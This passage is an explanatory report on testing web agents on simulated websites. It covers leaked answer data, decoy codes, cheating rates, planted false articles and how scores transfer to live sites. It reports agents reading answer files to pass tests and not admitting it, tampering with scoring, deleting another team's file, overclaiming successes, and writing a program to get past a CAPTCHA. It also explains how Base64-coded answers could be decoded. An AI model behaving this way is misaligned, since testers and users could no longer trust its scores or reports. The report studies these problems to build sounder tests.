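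An agent can also do part of the work and then guess. If it narrows the choice to Quay 4 and Dock 7 but doesn't compare their rents, it has an even chance of replying "Foss". The formula treats every question as either solved or guessed blindly, so its result is approximate.

### Reading the records behind the pages

Many simulated sites send all their records to the browser at the start, and code in the browser then selects which ones to display. If the flat-letting site works this way, the rent and letting agent of every flat are already on the visitor's computer before the first search. Someone using the site normally would not notice, but a web agent that can read the site's files or run its own code may be able to get the records directly. An agent that sees only screenshots, and can only click, type and scroll, has to use the pages.

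The earlier definition of a recoverable answer used P(D) for everything an agent could see on the site. If the agent can inspect the downloaded data, P(D) includes the whole database, and the agent can answer even a question that would otherwise require a hundred page visits by reading one file.

WebForge's 934 tasks run on sites of this kind. The sites have no server, so a tester can start one by opening a file. To protect the answers, Yuan and colleagues store the most sensitive values in coded form, make the site's program code hard to read, and add decoys.

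The agent has to book a wedding venue in May 2026 for 80 guests with premium catering. The date must be in one of the two cheaper price bands, which a coloured calendar shows as 15 to 31 May. The white roses must also be in full bloom, which a chart shows as 13 to 19 May. The user would also like a Saturday, and the only one that meets both conditions is 16 May. After a correct booking, the site displays a confirmation code, which the agent must report along with the total cost of $11,440.

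An incorrect booking also produces a code in the same format. There are four of these decoys:

- one for a suitable date that isn't a Saturday
- one for an unsuitable date
- one for the wrong catering
- one for the wrong number of guests

The code shows the tester what went wrong, but the agent can't tell from the code that it has made a mistake, so it can't keep trying until the site accepts the booking. The codes are also hard to guess, since each ends in five digits.

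WebForge stores the answer in Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Yuan and colleagues call this encryption, but Base64 has no secret key, so anyone who recognises it can reverse it. It will stop an agent from finding the answer by accident or with a simple text search, but not from deliberately decoding it. The example file also labels the correct code as the true answer, so the decoys are better at catching mistakes than at misleading an agent that has opened the file. WebForge grades only the final reply, so an agent that took the code from the file would pass.

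A stronger protection is to keep the records on a server that the agent can reach only through the website. The browser then receives only the results of each search. VeriEnv's sites, for example, have servers. The tester has to run and reset the server, which is more work than opening a file, and must make sure the server doesn't send fields the page never shows. The answer key and the checker should be on a separate machine or in an area the agent can't access. This is especially important if the agent has tools besides a browser, since a server offers little protection against an agent that can read its files.

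### How often agents cheat

Agents have sometimes taken answers from test files without being told to. The clearest figures come from cybersecurity tests, where agents have much more freedom than in a browser. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 leading models each attempted 23 tasks. Without special instructions, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, which included reading answer files and looking up published solutions. The average pass rate was 41.5% with the cheating and 26.1% without it. The strictest instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five leading models it tested on cyber tasks, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Most of them did not admit it when asked.

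*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, shows that cheating rates now differ greatly between models. The table gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash are from InternetUA's news report on the tracker, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

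| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates don't show how often the same models would read a website's data file, because Gray Swan defines cheating much more broadly. As Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the definition covers tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries that an agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. But the differences between models suggest that a poorly protected site could distort comparisons. It might barely affect GPT-6.2 Astra's score while making Gemini 3.8 Flash look much better at browsing than it is.

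### Controls for a careful test

A no-browser baseline measures memory and guessing together. The tester asks the model every question without giving it the website, and uses the score as g in the formula. If an agent scores 60% with the site and 20% without it, then p = (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 50%. The tester should also tell the model the possible answers, such as the names of the three letting agents, because an agent on the site would soon see them and could guess better than a model that hadn't. The baseline can't detect an agent that reads the site's files, because it is run without the site.

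Generating new data and a matching answer key for each run makes remembered answers useless. If an agent does much better on an older, published version of equal difficulty than on the new data, it has probably seen some of the answers before. New data do not stop an agent from guessing or from reading the current data file.

A log of the pages visited can expose all three problems. To answer the Dock 7 question by browsing, an agent has to see the rents of both Quay 4 and Dock 7, and the name of the firm that lets Dock 7. If it replies "Foss" without opening any page that shows these facts, the answer came from somewhere else. The tester's software should record the visits, because agents' own accounts can be incomplete. In WebForge's tests, several models, including GPT-5.2, did not properly keep step-by-step notes as instructed. On a site that sends all its records at once, the list of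 downloaded files looks the same for every agent, so the log must also include the agent's actions and what was on the screen.

Even a complete log doesn't prove that the agent used what it saw. In SynthWorlds, when the names were real, GPT-5-mini mentioned something in 35% of its steps that wasn't on any page it had visited. A log is therefore most informative when the data are fictional, because the agent then has no outside knowledge of the subject.

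A tester who suspects that agents are reading the files can also set a trap. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into coding tasks so that a program, rather than people or model judges, can count how often agents take them. On the flat-letting site, the tester could put a false answer, such as a letting agent called "Marsh", in a data file but on none of the pages. A web agent that answers "Marsh" has almost certainly read the file.

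## What can be measured on a simulated website that cannot be measured on the live web?

If a web agent finds the cheapest suitable flat on one live letting site but fails on another, the tester cannot tell which difference caused the failure, because the sites differ in layout, speed, number of listings and much else. A tester can copy a simulated website, change one thing and run the same agent again. If the change affects the records, rerunning the query gives the new answer key. For example, if the rent of Dock 7 rises from 1120 to 1200, Quay 4 becomes the cheapest two-bedroom flat in North that allows pets, and the key changes from "Foss" to "Vale". An agent that replies "Foss" on both versions is probably not comparing the rents.

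In *LoWAgent*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) used simulated sites to measure how a site's language affects web agents. They built six sites, including a shop and a railway booking service, and ran each in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic with the same code, records and tasks. They converted most prices to local currencies and recomputed the answers that depended on them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 86.4% of the 450 text tasks in English and 79.1% in Amharic. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, the figures were 64.2% and 30.9%. Real English and Amharic sites would also have had different products and layouts, but here the drop must come from the language or from mistakes in the translation, which native speakers checked.

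### The distance to the answer

A tester can measure how navigation distance affects an agent's score by moving a single fact. On the flat-letting site, the closing time of Foss's office could be on the home page, on Foss's own page or three menus further down. The question and the answer key, "16:30", stay the same, so a fall in the score would come from the extra navigation.

In *BaRA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) generated 50 small sites, each on a different topic, using three layouts. The simplest has everything on one page. The second has a home page with links to separate pages for text, images and videos, and the third puts all of these behind another entry page. But each topic has only one layout, and the main results combine all 50 sites, so they do not show how much an extra level of pages matters. Using the same topic in all three layouts would show this.

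Lee and colleagues can measure how completely an agent collects the contents of their simulated websites because they have the files. They also kept the sites fixed and removed the step in which their agent reviews a failed attempt and rewrites its instructions before trying again. The overlap between the text it collected and the text on the sites fell from 95% to 59%, while the result for images hardly changed.

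Yuan and colleagues grouped results on WebForge, their collection of 934 tasks, by the number of page changes each task involves. Gemini-3-Pro solved 86.5% of the tasks with the fewest page changes, 78.9% of those with three to five and 60.2% of those with six or more. But the groups contain different tasks, and those with more page changes usually required harder reasoning too (the correlation was 0.75, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together). The harder reasoning therefore probably explains some of the drop.

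### Difficulty and distraction

Distance is one of seven difficulty settings in WebForge, each with three levels. A language model chooses the levels before another model builds the site. A task is easy overall if at most two settings are at the middle level and none are at the top, and hard if at least two are at the middle level and at least two are at the top.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks |
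|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 86.4% | 82.1% | 58.0% | 75.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 74.7% | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.4% | 73.8% | 39.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.9% | 31.1% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 61.8% | 25.9% | 6.1% | 31.3% |

The first three models are within two points of each other on easy tasks but 19 points apart on hard ones, so a benchmark with only easy tasks would have made them look equally good. All five are about a year old, and newer models would probably score higher.

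The next table compares the lowest and highest levels of the other six settings for the strongest and weakest of these models.

| Setting | What the highest level involves | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5-Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options on a page | Six or more to consider | 84.8% → 51.2% | 59.2% → 7.4% |
| Actions on a page | Six or more, as in a long form | 84.0% → 65.0% | 61.5% → 3.0% |
| Visual complexity | For example, combining two charts | 90.8% → 55.8% | 50.1% → 12.6% |
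| Density of information | Key facts buried in long pages | 84.7% → 53.2% | 47.2% → 9.9% |
| Reasoning | Several steps or complex calculation | 91.4% → 58.3% | 51.2% → 6.4% |
| Risk | Irreversible actions without a clear warning | 80.6% → 23.1% | 40.3% → 0.0% |

The result for risk is weak evidence because only 13 tasks are at the highest risk level. Every other row in the table has at least 100 tasks at its highest level, but a task that is hard in one way is usually hard in others, so the table can't show the effect of each setting alone. Measuring that would require pairs of tasks that differ in only one setting.

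Yuan and colleagues made one clean comparison by running Gemini-3-Pro on the same tasks with and without screenshots. Without them, it had only the page's underlying structure and text. Removing the screenshots lowered its score from 90.8% to 87.4% on the tasks with the lowest visual complexity and from 55.8% to 28.9% on those with the highest.

WebForge also adds pop-up advertisements, cookie notices and loading delays to its sites. Because these are part of the finished sites, the scores don't show how much they affect an agent's performance. Monjur and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without such interruptions. The agent has to close a cookie notice when it arrives at the site. The next page it opens shows an advertisement for an app, with "Install the app" as the first link. Clicking that link ends the task in failure.

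| Model | English, no interruptions | English, with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | 49.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | 64.2% |

The interruptions reverse the ranking. Part of the drop comes from a harsh rule, since a person who clicked the wrong link on a real site could usually go back. Monjur and colleagues also ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have helped.

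In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 149 tasks across ten generated sites, first without any changes and then with each of six changes separately. A program checked whether the agent had reached certain milestones in each task. Computer science graduate students did the same tasks and reached every milestone under all seven conditions.

| Change to the site | Milestones reached by the models | Average steps taken by people |
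|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 7.0 |
| Redundant and misleading page code | 50% | 7.0 |
| Rotated, resized and shifted elements | 46% | 7.0 |
| Actions fail at random, 35% of the time | 46% | 10.3 |
| Pop-ups | 43% | 9.7 |
| Some buttons need a double click, with a notice | 31% | 7.8 |
| Some buttons need a double click, without a notice | 26% | 7.7 |

The double-click rule added less than one step for people but lowered the models' scores the most. Many agents kept repeating a single click that had no effect. They also became worse at judging their own work, and in the worst case claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved. A tester who saw only the final scores on a live site could easily have blamed the low scores on poor vision or planning.

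*RealGUINoise* (2026) includes 39 types of disturbance for websites, such as videos that start playing over the page. *WAREX* (2025) adds network errors, broken scripts and malicious pop-ups to existing benchmarks. Even the best agent clicked the malicious pop-up 87% of the time.

### Events at known times

Some tasks require an agent to wait, such as reporting when a share price reaches $500. On a live site, the tester can't choose when this happens or make it happen again for a second agent. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) solves this with ten simulated applications, including an email client, a calendar and a share-trading service. Each of its 100 tasks comes with a script of events that normally lasts ten minutes. The tester knows when the awaited event occurs, so the agent's reaction time is the time of its report minus the time of the event.

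In 38 tasks, the agent only has to notice the event and report it. In another 42, it also has to act, for example by applying for a job that mentions a certain skill. In the last 20, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still waiting at the end. Without these 20 tasks, an agent could pass all 38 of the first kind by always claiming success shortly before the ten minutes were up.

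Maldaner and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 two tools for waiting. One pauses the agent for a chosen number of seconds. The other compares the page with its earlier version every second and calls the model only when something has changed. They then repeated the experiment with the same events spread over 40 minutes.

| | Pause, 10 minutes | Watch for changes, 10 minutes | Pause, 40 minutes | Watch for changes, 40 minutes |
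|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 68 | 75 | 56 | 69 |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time when successful | 42 s | 52 s | 39 s | 55 s |

The seven-task difference in the shorter test could easily be chance, and the 13-task difference in the longer one is borderline. The difference in cost is much clearer. Agents with the pause tool tended to check every few seconds, so they reacted slightly faster but cost up to ten times as much. They also gave up too early more often. Of the 20 tasks in the ten-minute test where no event occurred, GPT-5.4 passed 14 when it used the pause tool and 19 when it watched for changes.

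The older GPT-4o passed all 20 of these tasks with the pause tool but completed only 14% of the tasks that required action. An agent that did nothing would also pass all 20, so that score means little without the scores on the other tasks.

### Questions with no answer

If an agent reports that a live shop does not sell a certain product, the tester may not know whether the product is missing or the agent searched badly. On a simulated site, the tester can query the hidden database, and an empty result shows that the product is missing.

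The most informative test is to ask the agent the same question on two versions of the site. On the flat-letting site, the tester could delete Quay 4 and Dock 7. No two-bedroom flat in North would then allow pets, so the agent should reply that there is none. Deleting Dock 7 alone would not be enough, because the correct answer would become Vale.

Researchers can also use the database to tell an invented answer from a mistaken one. An agent that replies "Reed" has probably overlooked the pet rule and chosen Mill 9, while one that names a firm absent from the records has made the name up. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) instead uses a model judge to decide whether an agent recognised that a task was impossible, an approach that suits tasks with no single fact to check.

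Monjur and colleagues include tasks with no answer but count them in the overall scores. The clearest separate figures for such tasks come from searches of text collections. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) took 400 questions from each of three datasets and removed the passages that supported the answers. A system that searched for exact words combined with logical conditions declined to answer 82.8% of the questions and gave unsupported wrong answers to 8.3%. A system that could also return loosely related passages declined 76.7% and gave unsupported wrong answers to 12.8%.

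The proposed explanation is that an exact search that finds nothing is a clear sign that the information is missing, while related passages can look like evidence. A tester could check this on a simulated shop by comparing a search page that shows "no results" with one that suggests similar products.

Deleting the evidence for an answer from a text collection is hard because other passages may also contain the answer. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) therefore removes the supporting articles and every other passage that contains the answer. It leaves out questions whose answers occur in more than 2,000 passages, because removing all of those would destroy too much of the collection. The experiment also had to count the correct answers that systems still gave after the deletion, perhaps from memory or from other passages. With a hidden database, deleting a flat's record removes the flat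 from every page that code fills, but a paragraph written by a language model might still mention it.

A low rate of invented answers can also be misleading. In *Beyond Top-K* (2026), one system invented no answers to five questions that a document could not answer. But it also declined to answer 8 of the 46 questions that the document could answer, so it may simply tend to decline. Five questions are too few to say much about how often it invents answers, but the example shows why a tester should also report how often a system declines answerable questions.

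### Planted false pages

A search on the live web can return false pages, and a tester often has no reliable list of them. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four fictional worlds in which they know every true answer. The worlds contain 15,476 articles on 77 sites, including news sites, blogs and research sites. The agent can search the articles and read them in full, but it does not click through web pages. To exclude questions that a model could answer from memory or by guessing, they asked GPT-5 each question four times without the search tool and dropped those it got right at least twice, which left 587 questions.

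Each agent answered every question both with ordinary search results and with a false article placed at the top of its first search. All the true articles were still available when the false one was added. For a question about the maximum fine under an invented law, at least four articles give the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million, cites a study that does not exist and calls the correct figure a common error.

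| | Ordinary results | One false article at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People (50 questions) | 98% | 93% |

The agents did not search much more when sources conflicted. GPT-5 used its tools 6.5 times per question with ordinary results and 6.6 times with the false article. In some runs it read several true articles and still gave the false figure. The human results show that people could answer the questions with the same tools, although the sample was small and came from one world.

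These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, scored almost zero even with ordinary results. This is odd, because o4-mini did best of the eight models in StressWeb, and the set-up may have put some models at a disadvantage. The experiment also makes two changes at once, adding a false article and ranking it first. Placing the same article tenth would show how much the ranking matters.

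A planted page is a fair test only if the agent has some reason to prefer the true source. If two equally official pages disagreed, the agent would have no sound way to choose between them. On the flat-letting site, a visitor's comment could claim that a firm called Hale now lets Dock 7, while the listing and Foss's own page both name Foss. If the agent answers "Hale", it probably relied on the comment.

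### Reliable success or luck

An agent that scores 60% may solve the same 60% of tasks every time, or it may have a 60% chance on each task. To tell which, the tester has to run the agent repeatedly and reset the site before each run. If the agent attempts every task three times, it will succeed all three times on 60% of tasks in the first case and about 22% (0.6³) in the second.

An agent can keep succeeding by luck when a test is repeated on the same data. For example, an agent that takes the first suitable flat in the list without comparing rents will succeed every time if the cheapest one happens to come first. A new random seed gives the site different flats in a different order, and the query computes the new answer key. With four suitable flats in random order, the shortcut will work only about a quarter of the time.

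Repeated runs are also less informative than new questions. Shah and Ozgur ran each of their 587 questions ten times, or 5,870 runs per model and condition. If all these runs were independent, the margin of error on GPT-5's 65.1% would be about 1.3 points. When they grouped the runs by world and repetition, the margin rose to 3.0 points.

How many tasks does a tester need to show that one agent is better than another? Suppose the agents' true success rates, p₁ and p₂, are 50% and 60%. The tester uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each agent gets its own random set of tasks, the number of tasks per agent is:

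n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With these success rates, n = 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 tasks per agent. With 100 tasks per agent, the tester could reliably detect a difference of about 20 points, but not a difference of 10 points.

Giving both agents the same tasks usually reduces the number of tasks needed to compare them, because an unusually hard task affects both. For example, if only the better agent succeeds on 20% of tasks and only the other succeeds on 10%, about 230 shared tasks are enough to detect the difference.

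Checker errors increase the number of tasks needed to detect a difference between agents. In the earlier example based on VeriEnv's error rate, these errors shrank a ten-point difference to 7.6 points, which takes about 660 tasks per agent to detect instead of 385.

A generator can easily produce this many tasks (VeriEnv has 7,400). But 385 versions of the question about the cheapest flat would test little more than one skill, so a broader comparison of the agents also requires different types of question and different sites.

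## Do scores on simulated websites predict scores on real ones?

With enough tasks, a tester can show that one agent beats another on a simulated site, but people will use the agents on real sites. Simulated scores could predict how agents rank there, so that the agent with the higher simulated score also does better on real sites. They could also predict success rates, so that an agent that completes 60% of simulated tasks also completes about 60% of similar real ones. Someone choosing between two agents needs only the ranking, but someone deciding whether to let an agent book flights unsupervised needs to know how often it will succeed.

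A simulation can rank agents correctly even if their scores on real sites are different. Suppose real sites block agents in a third of tasks and otherwise work just like the simulated ones. Two agents that score 60% and 45% in simulation would then score 40% and 30% on real sites.

### The same models on simulated and real tasks

Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *WebChoreArena*. They wrote 532 tedious tasks, such as adding up the comments on the top 40 posts in a forum, for four of WebArena's simulated sites. They also wrote 70 such tasks for real websites and ran three models on both sets.

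| Model | Simulated sites (532 tasks) | Real sites (70 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 4 tasks (5.7%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 17 tasks (24.3%) |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 22 tasks (31.4%) |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. But three models can finish in only six orders, so two unrelated tests would agree one time in six. GPT-4o is clearly the weakest, but with only 70 real tasks, GPT-5's five-task lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro could easily be chance.

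Scores on the simulated sites did not reliably predict how high scores would be on real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each scored about a third lower on the real sites, a bigger drop than chance would usually produce. GPT-4o scored slightly higher, but four successes are too few to mean much. The tasks on the real sites were different and may have been harder. Miyai and colleagues also found that many real sites blocked agents, and that content changed so often that they had trouble verifying the answers, but they do not say how many failures each problem caused. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones would probably score much higher on both sets.

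For chores like these, there is some reason to expect agents to rank similarly on real sites. Miyai and colleagues recorded whether each agent reached the page it needed. In the simulated shop, GPT-4o did so in 81% of tasks and GPT-5 in 83%, but GPT-4o completed only 4% of the tasks and GPT-5 44%. The models therefore differed mainly in how well they remembered, counted and calculated. An agent that loses count of the comments on a simulated forum will probably do the same on a real one.

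Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleWoB*, made a similar comparison for mobile apps. They had coding agents build imitations of 63 apps, including Gmail, Reddit and Spotify, and based 120 tasks on what 86 people said they wanted from an agent. Five agents attempted these tasks, as well as 20 similar ones in 17 real apps, where people checked the results. In one of the real-app tasks, the agent had to report the cheapest of the top five flights from Beijing to Shanghai for each of the next three days.

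The five agents finished in the same order on the real apps as on the imitations. Five agents can finish in 120 orders, so this match is much less likely to be luck than a match among three would be. But the top two, seed-1.8 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 42.5% and 38.8% on the imitations. They differed by less than one task in 20, so the results on the real apps could not confirm which is better. The match is better evidence that strong agents stay ahead of weak ones.

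These agents rank quite differently on AndroidWorld, another simulated benchmark, which runs open-source apps on an emulated phone. GUI-Owl-1.5 has the highest score of the five there, at 71.6%, but it came last on Liu and colleagues' imitations, with 9.2%. It did not attempt the tasks that required a structured answer, and it scored only 14.9% on the rest. The five AndroidWorld scores are within eight points of each other, so their exact order may be chance, but they give no reason to expect GUI-Owl-1.5 to be the weakest agent on real apps. Developers may have tuned their agents to AndroidWorld, which is older and widely used. Rankings may carry over to real apps from some simulations but not others.

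The evidence for WebForge's generated sites is weaker. Yuan and colleagues compare its ranking of models with that of the Browser Use Benchmark, which has 100 hard tasks from several other collections. Gemini 3 Pro is ahead of Claude 4.5 Sonnet on both, and an OpenAI model is further down. But that model is GPT-5.2 on WebForge and GPT-5 on the other benchmark, so the comparison covers only two models. They also note that removing screenshots hurt agents on WebForge much as it did on VisualWebArena, but VisualWebArena's sites are simulated too, so this similarity is not evidence about the live web. They leave a formal study of the correlation to future work.

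Two models with similar scores can switch places on the same sites when the agent program changes. This program decides what the model sees and how it takes notes. Miyai and colleagues ran several models on simulated chores with two such programs. With BrowserGym, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 37.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.8%. With AgentOccam, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 31.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. A tester who uses one program on simulated sites and another on live ones may therefore see the ranking reverse because of the program rather than the sites.

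### ClawBench's case against simulated scores

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from InfiniteWeb's) has 153 tasks on 144 live websites, such as ordering groceries, booking appointments and applying for jobs. A person first completes each task and identifies the final request to the site, such as the one that submits an order. When an agent sends that request, the test software blocks it so that no real order is placed, and saves its contents. A model judge then compares the agent's run with the person's.

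| Model | Tasks completed | Median actions per run | Runs that failed by reaching the 30-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 61 | 17.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 37 | 5.2% |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 61 | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 60 | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 63 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 39 | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 4 | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 16 | 7.2% |

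There were 68 tasks that no model completed. By contrast, *ClawBench*, Neurohive's online article about the benchmark, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 66.4% on WebArena-Verified and 72.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong scores on existing benchmarks do not transfer to everyday tasks that change something on a live site. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026), repeated the scores in September and wrote that high sandbox scores fell almost to zero on real websites, although Claude Sonnet 4.6's score halved.

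Newer models have replaced most of those in the table, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now. The project's leaderboard, TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench*, now includes a second set of 130 newer tasks on 63 platforms. To grade them, a program first checks whether the agent's final request went to the right address in the right form, and then a model judge checks the contents.

Live websites may not be the cause of the gap between 66.4% and 33.3%, because the tasks, the agent software and the grading also differ. Changing the tasks alone can lower scores by as much. GPT-4o scored 42.8% on WebArena, but no more than 6.8% when Miyai and colleagues gave it harder tasks on the same simulated sites.

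Scores on two live benchmarks can differ even more. Yuan and colleagues point out that Browser Use, a widely used agent program, had a reported score of about 90% on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on 15 live sites. It scored 30% on Online-Mind2Web, which has 136 live sites and stricter human grading. Someone who compared a simulated score only with the WebVoyager figure might conclude that the live web is easy.

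ClawBench also consists entirely of action tasks, so it provides little evidence about information questions. Online-Mind2Web would be a better comparison for these, because Zhang and colleagues classify its tasks as read-only. But Princeton's leaderboard for it, *Online Mind2Web*, has paused adding new models while its team works on measuring reliability, so it can't show whether the newest agents' simulated scores match their scores on live sites.

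ClawBench's ranking of models casts more doubt on simulated tests than its low scores do. On WebForge, Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 3 Flash by 75.9% to 67.1%. On ClawBench, Gemini 3 Flash completed almost twice as many tasks as the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ran out of time in over a third of its runs. GPT-5.4 came second to last, largely because it gave up early. It ended 85 of its 153 runs itself, and its median run had only four actions. The two benchmarks used different model versions and agent software, so comparing them is not a clean test of whether rankings carry over, but the results suggest that persistence and speed may matter more on live sites than on simulated ones.

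The judge adds some doubt about the weaker models' scores. Zhang and colleagues had people grade all 153 runs for each of two models. For GPT-5.4, the judge passed 10 runs, the people passed 13, and their verdicts matched on 85% of runs, which leaves 23 disagreements. Since 10 and 13 add up to 23, no run was passed by both the judge and the people. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same calculation gives 47 runs that both passed. When an agent fails nearly every task, the overall agreement rate can be as high as 85% even if the judge and the people disagree about every success.

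None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the live web, which would require testing the same agents on the same tasks, with the same grading, on both a live site and a close copy of it.

### An agent's failures and a site's refusals

Defenders of simulated tests can reply that a score on live sites counts both the agent's own failures and cases where a site blocked it. In one ClawBench task, the agent had to find a one-bedroom apartment in central Toronto on Zillow for under $3,500 a month, then apply for it. Before GLM-5 could search, Zillow required it to press and hold a button to show that it was human. GLM-5 tried to simulate the press, correctly identified the test as a bot detector, and tried other ways to pass it. It then moved to a different rental site, where it typed "Toronto downtown" into the search box and stopped.

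GLM-5 failed this task, and it was at fault for switching sites. But the run does not show whether it could have compared the apartments and filled in the form. A simulated copy of Zillow would not have blocked it, so a run there would have shown whether it could.

Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed runs and found that anti-bot systems had blocked eight. In another five, the agent got stuck at a login or sign-up page. The results by type of task fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 62% of the shopping tasks but none of the eight job-search tasks, and anti-bot systems stopped agents on the job sites Indeed and ZipRecruiter, among other sites.

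To separate the two kinds of failure, let b be the share of tasks that sites block and c the share of the remaining tasks that the agent completes. The live score is then:

live score = (1 − b) × c

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 51 of the 153 tasks and failed 102. If sites blocked the agent in 8 of every 26 failures, they blocked about 31 tasks, so b is about 20%. The agent completed 51 of the other 122 tasks, so c is about 42%. If the login failures also count as refusals and do not overlap with the blocked runs, c rises to 50%. These estimates are rough because they rely on a sample of 26 runs. They suggest that refusals explain only part of the difference in scores between ClawBench and WebArena-Verified.

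Other failures in the sample were the agent's own, such as stopping before the final step. The wrong-product category is less clear. One task asked for a Big Mac and a 20-piece box of McNuggets from the delivery service DoorDash, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 put both in the cart. Zhang and colleagues count this as a wrong product because the reference called for two boxes of ten. The run would have failed anyway, since the agent never completed a valid order, but the example shows how hard it is to define a correct result when the tester does not control the shop.

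A simulated site can at best predict c. Whether b should count depends on what the tester wants to know. An agent that the site blocks is useless to someone who needs groceries, however well it compares prices, but a developer trying to improve its price comparison can treat blocked runs as missing data. A live benchmark could serve both by reporting b and c separately.

Blocking can also reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A completes 50% of the tasks it can attempt and agent B completes 45%. If sites block A on 40% of tasks and B on 20%, their live scores are 30% and 36%. A simulation would correctly rank A as better at browsing, but B would be more useful on real sites. The blocked share can change when a site updates its defences, so an agent's live score may fall without any change to the agent.

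### What simulated sites usually leave out

Live sites have many things besides blocking that most simulated sites lack. A tester can add several of them to a simulated site, and researchers have measured the effect of some.

| What is missing | Can a tester add it? | Evidence on its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking and CAPTCHAs | Only roughly | Blocked 8 of 26 failed runs in ClawBench's sample |
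| Logins and verification codes | Yes | Stopped 5 of the same 26 runs |
| Redesigns | Yes | Moving and resizing elements lowered StressWeb's average score from 54% to 46% |
| Outdated or contradictory sources | Yes | One false article lowered GPT-5's score from 65% to 18% in Synthetic Web |
| Advertising | Yes | Pop-ups lowered StressWeb's average score from 54% to 43% |
| Hostile text | Yes | The best agent in WAREX clicked malicious pop-ups 87% of the time |
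| Questions that no database can answer | Yes, but without an exact answer key | No comparable measurement |

The figures for blocking and logins come from watching agents fail on live sites. The others come from experiments on simulated sites or articles, so they show that a problem can hurt an agent's performance, but not how often agents would run into it on the real web.

A simulated website can easily include a CAPTCHA page, but the commercial bot detectors that can block agents on real sites are much harder to imitate. These detectors can react to how a visitor behaves, and Zhang and colleagues found that agents type unnaturally and lack normal mouse movements. People completed all 153 tasks in the same recording environment, in a median time of under four and a half minutes. A simulated barrier can still test how an agent responds to being blocked. The best response would usually be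 to tell the user, but in one run on the document editor Overleaf, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent part of its time writing a program to solve the CAPTCHA.

On the live web, requests for a code, email confirmation or billing details stopped agents at the final step on several of ClawBench's hardest sites. Yuan and colleagues say their generated sites can imitate a simple login in the browser. A code sent by email is harder to imitate because the agent needs an inbox that receives it. MyPCBench's 17 linked sites already include an email service, so a similar design could provide that inbox. The tester could then run each task with and without the login to measure its effect.

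If a simulated site always looks the same, developers can fit an agent to that one version. Miyai and colleagues, for example, gave their agents tips for each simulated site, such as where to find past orders. A redesign of a real shop could make such tips useless or misleading. With a set of designs like TimeWarp's, a tester can give an agent the same task on different layouts.

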